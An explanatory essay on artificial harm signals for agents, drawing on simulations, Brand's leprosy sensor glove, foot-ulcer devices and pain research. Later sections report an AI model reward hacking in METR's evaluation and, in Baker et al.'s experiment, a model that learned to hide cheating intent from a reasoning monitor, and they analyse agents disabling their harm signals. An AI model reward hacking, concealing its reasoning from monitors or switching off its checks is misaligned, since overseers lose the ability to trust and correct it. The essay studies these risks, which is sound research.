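Each worker starts at 16 and retires by 65. Every year he chooses a mix of eight kinds of work. He picks the most productive mix that he expects will keep his pain below a fixed limit, and he expects no pain from work he has never tried or has forgotten. A kind of work hurts only while he does it. Laying floors on the knees is the most productive kind, and it wears out the joint. Some knees wear out faster than others, and a worker can't find out how durable his own are without damaging them. His career ends early if he can no longer produce half of what a healthy worker does.

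Maass ran the same 2,000 knees under different conditions. The last two rows of the table are for agents that a separate process had trained over many simulated lives.

| Worker | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort and feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but remembers only the latest year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spares his knees from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
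| Trained over many lives, feels nothing | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Trained over many lives, feels and remembers | 59.9 | 32.9 |

Feeling and remembering strain added 4.4 years on average, while feeling it without a lasting memory added one year. Of the workers who remembered strain, 69.3% gained years and none lost any, although 23.1% produced less over their careers.

The forgetful workers kept going back to work that had hurt them. When kneeling hurt too much, a worker would switch to the most productive work he didn't expect to hurt, such as laying carpet, which is nearly as hard on the knees. By the time that hurt too, he had forgotten that kneeling hurt and went back to it. This happened an average of 6.6 times per career, but never to the workers who remembered. In their last five working years, the forgetful workers spent 70% of their time on their knees, the same as workers who felt no pain,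 compared with 44% for those who remembered.

In a further test, workers who forgot even the latest year's pain gained nothing from feeling it, because they chose each year's work before it hurt and always expected no pain. The one-year gain for the forgetful workers depends on how the program broke ties. Several choices were often equally good under their rule, and the gain ranged from about half a year to a year.

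### What the outer loop can supply instead

A floor layer who spared his knees from the first day lasted longer than one who learned from pain. Maass considers this comparison unfair because a newcomer doesn't know which work is gentlest. That is reasonable for a single floor layer, but an outer loop can build such knowledge into an agent before its life begins.

This is why the trained agents gained so little. Even without the pain signal and memory, they worked until 59.2, because training over many lives had taught them a cautious schedule. Adding both gave them 0.65 more years and reduced their output by 0.54. Before the run, Maass had set a target of at least two extra years with no loss of output, and the agents met neither condition. For an engineer who can train agents on thousands of simulated bodies, 0.65 years is a better guide than 4.4 to what a pain signal with memory would add.

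Maass also varied how much pain workers expected from work they had never tried. When they expected none, memory accounted for 76% of the total benefit. When their expectations matched the strain on a fresh knee, it accounted for 60%, and when they overestimated the strain by about half, memory added nothing. Inheriting good expectations can therefore reduce how much an agent needs to remember.

Workplace rules can also replace remembered pain. The simulation requires a minimum amount of kneeling because the trade demands it. When Maass also capped kneeling at the level measured in real floor layers, workers with pain and memory did worse than those without. They lost 1.02 years on average, and 43.6% of them had shorter careers. Maass leaves this version out of the main results because real floor layers feel pain, so the measured level probably already reflects their efforts to protect themselves.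 That is reasonable, but it means the main result applies only where nothing else stops workers from ruining their knees.

### A care robot that remembered too much

In another simulation, a robot lifted patients until it lost its certification. It lasted 51.5 months without any signal of wear and 323.3 months with the signal but no memory. Adding memory reduced this to 289.2 months and also lowered the robot's output.

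The floor layer needed memory because each kind of work hurt only while he was doing it. The robot could calculate the strain of every activity, including those it had never tried, from its motor readings and a known table of how much each activity loads the motors. It could therefore go straight to the gentlest work. Memory made it shift further towards gentle work than was good for its service life, which Maass calls over-protection. In a trained version of the robot, memory made no statistically significant difference.

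Memory was much more useful in a simulated fleet of machines. Each machine could do eight kinds of work, one of which was dangerous for that machine, and an agent could learn which one only from an incident. Each incident made further ones much more likely, and a machine was scrapped after its third. Trained agents lost 15% of their machines with both the signal and the memory, 55% without the signal, and 53% without the memory.

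These figures come from a favourable training setting. With the default amount of randomness in training, the full system lost a median of 38%, well above the 15% target Maass had set in advance. A different, gradient-free training method found agents that lost no machines even without the memory component. These agents could still remember a safe choice because they observed their own previous action, so repeating the choice reminded them to keep making it.

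### When protection after an injury pays

In a simplified model of these cases, an agent can do heavy work or switch to lighter work that earns $c$ less per step. Before the first injury, either kind of work has a probability $p$ of causing harm at each step. Afterwards, heavy work has a higher probability, $p^+$, while lighter work stays at $p$. If each harm costs $L$, switching after the first injury pays when

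$$c < (p^+ - p)\,L$$

With $p = 0.01$, $p^+ = 0.05$ and $L = 100$, the limit is 4 per step. Switching to lighter work therefore gains the agent 1 per step if that work earns 3 less, but loses it 1 per step if the work earns 5 less. For the fleet, Maass used field data on disk drives to set the increase in risk at fourteenfold, which would make $p^+$ 0.14 here and raise the limit to 13.

The agent has to remember the injury to get this benefit. With 50 steps left, an agent that forgets after one step gets at most a fiftieth of it.

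The formula assumes that the risk stays high for good, but many injuries heal. Suppose lighter work earns 3 less per step and the risk returns to normal after 20 of the remaining 100 steps. An agent that protects itself for only those 20 steps ends up 20 ahead of one that ignores the injury. An agent that protects itself for all 100 loses 3 on each of the other 80 steps, so it ends up 220 behind. The best retention therefore depends on how long the danger lasts, which makes it hard to set for an agent that can't tell when it has healed.

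It also matters how heavily the agent weighs pain. Maass proves that, as this weight rises, an agent goes from too little protection to too much. If the weight is $g$ and each harm causes 50 units of pain, the limit in the example becomes

$$(p^+ - p)(L + 50g) = 0.04 \times (100 + 50g)$$

Suppose a weight of 1 correctly reflects how bad the pain is, and at that weight the agent should switch to lighter work whenever it would lose less than 6 in earnings. An agent with a weight of 0.2 has a limit of 4.4 instead, so it will keep doing heavy work even when it would lose only 5 by switching. An agent with a weight of 3 has a limit of 10, so it will switch even when it would lose 8.

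When an agent can only choose between heavy and light work, many weights lead to the same decision, so a rough setting may be good enough. But if it can adjust its workload smoothly, only one weight gives exactly the right amount of protection. A weight that an outer loop tuned for one job is therefore likely to be wrong for another with different rewards or risks.

### A high score with permanent pain

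The chronic pain model from Eckert and colleagues is an extreme case of persistence, because the belief in pain stays high whatever happens. Petrowski and Gašić gave learning agents either this model or the normal one, and the agents with the chronic model sometimes did better.

The agents spent 5,000 steps in a seven-by-seven grid and scored a point for each step on a food square. The food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Each agent learned from a measure that the paper calls well-being, which was a "happiness" value minus the belief in pain times a weight. Happiness depended on food and, in some versions, on expectations or comparisons with a standard. A step counted as noxious when happiness was below zero.

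The researchers tried more than 300,000 reward functions and ranked them by average food score over 300 lives. Among agents whose happiness combined food with expectations, the best one with the chronic model scored 4,215, compared with 3,814 for the best with the normal model and 2,371 for the best with no pain. The chronic model also produced the worst scores in this category. But the best chronic-model agent's total well-being was negative throughout its life, and its momentary well-being rose only to about zero, and only while it was on the food.

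The chronic model's belief in pain stays at about 0.78, so it acts as a constant penalty. That probably explains the result, and it has little to do with remembering harm. The effect is clearest in the agents whose happiness came from food alone. The best chronic agent of this type counted food as 0.7 and gave pain a weight of 0.9, so the penalty was 0.9 × 0.78, or 0.70. This cancelled the food almost exactly, making each step on the food worth about zero and every other step worth −0.70.

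The chronic agent can easily abandon a corner when the food moves, because it has learned that staying on the food is worth about zero. Its estimate turns negative after a single step without food, and any route it hasn't tried may then look better. An agent that gets 1 for each step on the food and no penalty learns, with the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, that staying there is worth about 100. After the food has gone, that estimate shrinks by at most 1% each time the agent stays, so the empty corner looks attractive for a long time.

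The same arithmetic suggests that this success could be fragile. If the food became twice as valuable, the chronic agent would get 0.7 for each step on it, and staying would be worth about 70. The agent would then probably be slow to leave an empty corner, like an agent without the penalty. Petrowski and Gašić did not test this, but the poor scores elsewhere in the category show that the chronic model works well only with suitable settings.

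An outer loop that selects on score alone would keep the winning chronic agent and discard the normal one, even though the chronic agent's well-being is negative. Petrowski and Gašić do not claim that their agents feel pain, but anyone who thinks an agent's well-being might matter would have to include it in what the outer loop measures. A permanently high pain reading is also useless as a warning, since it is the same in danger and in safety.

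The chronic model's advantage almost disappears when the comparison includes every type of happiness. The best chronic agent then scored 4,235.5 and the best normal one 4,222.5, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A loop that kept only the top scorer could therefore select a permanent penalty over an informative signal for almost no gain. To avoid this, engineers could rerun the leading candidates with slightly different weights and food values, and keep one that still scores well.

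## Whether an agent heeds the signal or works around it

A cost signal can respond to the right harms, extend to the right cases and last the right length of time, and still fail to protect an agent that ignores it or switches it off. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy patients in Louisiana, ran into this problem around 1970, when he tried to build an artificial replacement for pain. Leprosy damages the nerves, and Brand had come to think his patients lost fingers and feet mainly because they kept injuring themselves without feeling it.

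### A pain that patients could unplug

*The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes how a team built pressure and temperature sensors into a glove and a sock. The first version warned the wearer through a device like a hearing aid, which hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing noise at real danger. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the noise, decide it was another false alarm, and carry on. He had some reason to doubt the signal, because short circuits did cause false alarms. The team also tried blinking lights, which worked no better.

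The team then tried electric shocks to the armpit, where leprosy usually leaves sensation intact. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishments for breaking rules, and did not connect them with danger to their hands. Brand watched one of his most conscientious volunteers, Charles, try to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine. Charles pulled hard on the wrench, got a shock and stopped. Then he reached under his arm, disconnected a wire, forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

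Charles understood the device and apparently wanted its protection, since he plugged it back in, but he didn't want it for that bolt. Brand concluded that any system that left patients free to choose would fail, and he abandoned the project after five years and more than a million dollars. The project might have failed even with more obedient patients, because each sensor cost about $450 and a set lasted only a week or two.

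Brand was probably too pessimistic about warnings that people can ignore. Abbott, Chatwin and colleagues (2019), in *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites*, studied people with diabetes who had nerve damage and a recent foot ulcer. All wore pressure-sensing insoles, and a randomly chosen group also got smartwatch alerts with instructions for relieving the pressure. The group that got alerts had a 71% lower rate of new ulcers (4 in 11,835 person-days, compared with 10 in 8,638 for the others). The result is fragile, because the share of patients who developed an ulcer did not differ significantly (4 of 32 and 6 of 26) and only 58 of the 90 recruits finished. The insole's maker also paid for part of the study.

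*Stepping Forward* (Lazarou, Fiska and colleagues, 2024), a review of such devices, describes patients who learned to ease the pressure before an alert came. They avoided the signal by removing its cause, which is how a harm signal is supposed to work. Shifting weight off a foot takes only a moment, but to heed his signal Charles would have had to leave the bolt where it was. People may be more likely to override a warning when heeding it means giving up a lot.

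Doctors have also tested what happens when patients cannot take off a cast walker, a knee-high boot that takes pressure off a foot ulcer. In *Evaluation of removable and irremovable cast walkers* (2005), 50 patients wore either a removable walker or an irremovable one. According to Lazarou and colleagues, ulcers healed in 82.6% of patients with the irremovable walker and 51.9% of those with the removable one. *Development and Validation of an Algorithm to Objectively Quantify Adherence* reports that removable walkers relieve pressure about as well as a full cast, and attributes their poorer results to patients taking them off. The wider evidence is less certain. *Rehabilitation for people wearing offloading devices for diabetes-related foot ulcers* pooled four trials and found that the odds of healing by 12 weeks were 2.69 times as high with casts that patients could not remove, but the 95%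 confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 7.45.

### Pain that has lost its urgency

A signal can also persist but lose its influence, as in morphine patients who still feel pain but no longer mind it, and in people with pain asymbolia. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) discusses six patients with asymbolia who did not pull away from painful stimuli or react to threatening gestures. They also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

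People who have had lobotomies don't mind pain, but they still flinch, sometimes more than before. So an agent can withdraw from a harm without planning to avoid it. A robot might likewise jerk its arm away from a hot plate and then plan to touch it again.

On one interpretation of asymbolia, which Gerrans partly accepts, the pain no longer feels like the patient's own. Brand explained his patients' resentment similarly. A jolt in the armpit had no natural link to the hand in danger, so they did not treat it as information about themselves.

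The human evidence is thin. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases of asymbolia since it was first described in 1928. The six patients had had strokes that affected the insula, a region deep in the brain, but according to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, the damage often extended into neighbouring areas and no study had replicated the finding. *Synapse-specific opioid modulation of thalamo-cortico-striatal circuits* reports that opioids blunt both the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness, so morphine does not separate the two cleanly either.

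Experiments on mice more clearly separate the unpleasantness of pain from the ability to detect it. In *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024), morphine reduced behaviour that reflects the unpleasantness of lasting nerve pain, without changing the animals' reflexes or their ability to detect a stimulus. A gene therapy aimed at the kind of brain cells morphine acts on had a similar effect, and the researchers could turn it on at will. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) calls this an "off switch" for pain felt in the brain. The therapy has not yet reached human trials.

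An engineer who inspected only the harm sensor could easily miss the same fault in an agent, because the sensor might be accurate while the planner gives its reading almost no weight. To find the fault, the engineer would have to raise the reading artificially and see whether the agent changed its plans.

### Interference from outside

Brand's patients lost their sense of pain to leprosy, and the loss may have benefited the bacterium that causes it. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (Lozo, Aktipis and Alcock, 2025) explains that the bacterium invades cells that support the nerves and makes the nerve fibres degenerate, which helps it survive. Pain-sensing nerves alert the brain and also release chemicals that help organise the local immune response, so a microbe that disables them may face a weaker immune attack as well as a less careful host.

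Other organisms use less destructive methods. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* dulls gut pain in mice by activating opioid receptors, and a drug that blocks those receptors reverses the effect. The saliva of some biting insects numbs the skin, which may help them finish feeding before the host notices.

Some pathogens benefit from causing more pain. *Streptococcus pyogenes* produces a toxin that activates pain nerves, and the nerves then release a substance that suppresses the immune response to the bacterium. The Guinea worm causes burning pain as it emerges through the skin. People often soak the leg in cold water for relief, and the worm then releases its larvae into the water. Lozo and colleagues speculate that this pain serves the worm, and accept that pain during an infection can also be a side effect that benefits neither the host nor the pathogen.

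They suggest that hosts could counter such interference by adjusting their sensitivity to pain, and that some chronic pain, such as pain after shingles, may result from this kind of arms race. This is a hypothesis, but engineers face a similar problem, because keeping the switch out of an agent's reach is not enough if somebody else can reach it. A burglar might set off a guard robot's harm signal to drive it away from a door, and a careless employer might suppress the signal to make the robot lift heavier loads. Making the signal more sensitive would make it harder for the employer to suppress but easier for the burglar to set off.

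### Warning, price and limit

A designer can connect a harm signal to an agent's planner as a warning, a price or a limit. A warning is information that the planner may use or disregard. A price counts against an action in the agent's objective, and a limit rules out any action whose predicted harm is too high. If $R(a)$ is the reward the agent expects from action $a$, and $C(a)$ is the harm it predicts, the agent chooses $a$ as follows:

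$$\text{Warning:}\quad \max_a\; R(a)$$

$$\text{Price:}\quad \max_a\; R(a) - \lambda\, C(a)$$

$$\text{Limit:}\quad \max_a\; R(a) \quad \text{subject to } C(a) \le d$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of harm and $d$ is the maximum harm allowed. Under a warning, the planner takes harm into account only if it predicts that the harm will reduce later rewards.

Suppose a repair robot finds a stuck valve. It can call a technician, which earns 10 and does 1 unit of harm to its arm, or force the valve, which earns either 30 or 60 and does 8 units of harm. The penalty is 5 per unit of harm, and the limit is 5 units. With only a warning, the planner expects each unit of harm to reduce its later rewards by 1. The table gives the score of each option for both values of forcing the valve.

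| Design | Call a technician | Force the valve for 30 | Force the valve for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 22 | 52 |
| Price | 5 | −10 | 20 |
| Limit | 10 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

If the signal is a warning, the robot forces the valve whether the reward is 30 or 60. If the signal is a penalty weighed against the reward, the robot calls the technician when forcing the valve would earn 30, but forces it when that would earn 60. If the signal is a limit, the robot calls the technician however large the reward.

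Human pain usually discourages an action without making it impossible. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that pain "cannot and must not be overridden", but it also gives the example of someone who saws off a trapped hand to survive. People can't reduce the pain at will, however. The same essay mentions functions that are harder to override, such as breathing. Nobody can die by refusing to breathe, though a person can refuse food until they die.

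These distinctions matter much less if the agent can turn the signal off. If disconnecting it costs the agent $k$, the most it ever has to pay for a harmful act is

$$\min(\lambda C,\; k)$$

Forcing the valve earns 30 and normally carries a penalty of 40. If the robot can disconnect the signal for a penalty of 2, forcing the valve scores 28, which beats calling the technician. A limit that the robot can disconnect for the same penalty likewise becomes a penalty of 2. Charles accepted roughly that sort of penalty when he reached under his arm.

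This calculation assumes that the agent is trying to keep the signal's reading low. If it is trying to avoid the damage itself, disconnecting the sensor doesn't help, because the valve will damage its arm just as much. Training an agent to care about the damage would therefore be safer than hiding the switch, but an agent that learns from a signal has no other way to learn what counts as damage.

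### A limit in the wrong place

Now suppose a fault makes the robot's sensors predict 8 units of harm from forcing the valve when the true figure is 2. With a penalty of 5 per unit of harm, forcing the valve for a reward of 30 is really worth 20, compared with 5 for calling the technician. The robot calls the technician and loses 15, whether it uses the penalty or a limit on predicted harm. If the reward is 60, the robot with the penalty forces the valve and loses nothing, while the robot with the limit still calls the technician and loses 45. If the reward is 1,000, the robot with the limit loses 985.

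If the signal overstates the harm from one option by $e$ units, an agent that treats the signal as a penalty with weight $\lambda$ loses at most $\lambda e$ in a single decision, which is 30 here. It still chooses that option if it is better than the others by more than this amount. The loss has no such bound for an agent that treats the signal as a limit, because the error can rule out an option however good it is.

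A limit can also allow an action it should block. If forcing the valve does 8 units of harm but the robot predicts 4 from its sensor readings, a 5-unit limit allows it. The limit may also rule out every available action. In a burning building, standing still and running through the flames might both exceed 5 units, so the designer has to specify in advance what the robot should do in that case.

Irremovable walkers have a similar problem. The *Australian guideline on offloading treatment for foot ulcers* warns that they may cause further ulcers in feet too deformed to fit them, and strongly suggests a custom-made cast for those patients. Someone with numb feet may not notice the damage, and could not take the boot off even if they did.

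A limit is therefore easiest to justify when a single mistake would be irreversible and needless refusals would do little harm. When an agent can recover from the damage, a penalty is usually better, because a large enough benefit can outweigh an error in the signal.

### Whether reward hacking is the same thing

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured signal without achieving what the signal was meant to track. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model did this in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set. When METR asked the model about such behaviour afterwards, it acknowledged that this was not what the user wanted, so a failure to understand the goal does not explain the cheating.

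But this is evidence of exploiting a reward. The model raised a score, and it had no harm signal to ignore or disable. To be comparable to Charles, an agent would have to lower a cost signal without reducing the harm.

An experiment by OpenAI researchers came closer to this. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its written reasoning. They added a penalty when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The penalty had mostly trained the model to avoid detection, much as Byrnes expects a penalty for lying to act as a penalty for getting caught.

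This counts as working around a cost signal, but it differs from what Charles did. He foresaw a shock and removed it for a single act. The training may have reinforced whatever reasoning happened to escape the penalty, without the model planning to escape it. People also designed the penalty, and it applied to misconduct rather than damage. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce ways around a penalty, but much weaker evidence that an agent would switch off a meta-learned cost signal that had shaped its behaviour from the start.

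To test this directly, researchers could put agents with such a signal in a simulation that includes a switch for turning the signal off, and vary how hard the switch is to use. They would record the true damage separately. Suppose the signal's total reading fell by 80% during training. The agents would be heeding the signal if the damage also fell by 80%, and working around it if the damage fell by only 10%.

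### Who should be able to correct the signal

Branwen thinks it would be unsafe for people to be able to switch off their own pain, because they reason too badly and have too much to learn within one life. Even a much better planner might not be safe with such a switch, though this argument alone suggests it would be. It would also be better at finding reasons to use the switch, and it might predict harm accurately without minding it.

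Chronic pain is the obvious objection to a signal that nobody can overrule, because such a signal will go on hurting a patient whose injury has healed. Brand's patients with rheumatoid arthritis show that allowing an override also has risks. Their pain was making their lives miserable, and they begged him for relief. But he thought it was also the reason they still had all their fingers, and he guessed that most of them would destroy their hands within days or weeks if they could switch it off.

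Part of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish overruling a signal from correcting it. An agent that weighs the signal against its other goals can accept some harm for a good reason without changing the signal. Correcting the signal changes every later decision, and designers can leave corrections to people outside the agent.

Medicine already has arrangements of this kind. *Commitment devices in the treatment of diabetic foot ulcers* (Jarl, 2019) proposes that patients think of an irremovable boot as a restriction they choose now to protect themselves from later temptation. One participant in a study of sealed shoes said he liked not being tempted to walk without them. The patient agrees to the restriction, and a clinician can take the boot off if it does harm.

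Restrictions like this may not teach the patient much. Jarl reports that about 40% of patients get a new ulcer within a year of healing, when they are back in shoes they can remove. He suspects this is partly because they credit the cure to the boot itself and not to having worn it all the time. Likewise, an agent that behaved well under a limit might behave no better than before once the limit is gone.

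Outside correction is also slow. If a wrong limit loses the repair robot 45 on each job and the robot does ten jobs a day, a week's delay in fixing the limit loses 3,150. An agent that can't change its own limit also has a reason to persuade the people who can. Those people need a record of damage that the agent can't edit, or they will have to rely on the agent's account of whether the limit is wrong.

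People who can mute an agent's harm signal may have their own reasons for doing so. Brand and Yancey describe a professional basketball game before which the team doctor injected a strong painkiller into Bob Gross's badly injured ankle, in three places. During the game there was a loud snap. Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed with a broken bone, and the injury ended his career early. The doctor could not feel Gross's pain and worked for a team that wanted him on the court. Whoever can mute an agent's harm signal should be accountable for the damage that follows, and should not profit from the extra work the agent does while the signal is muted.
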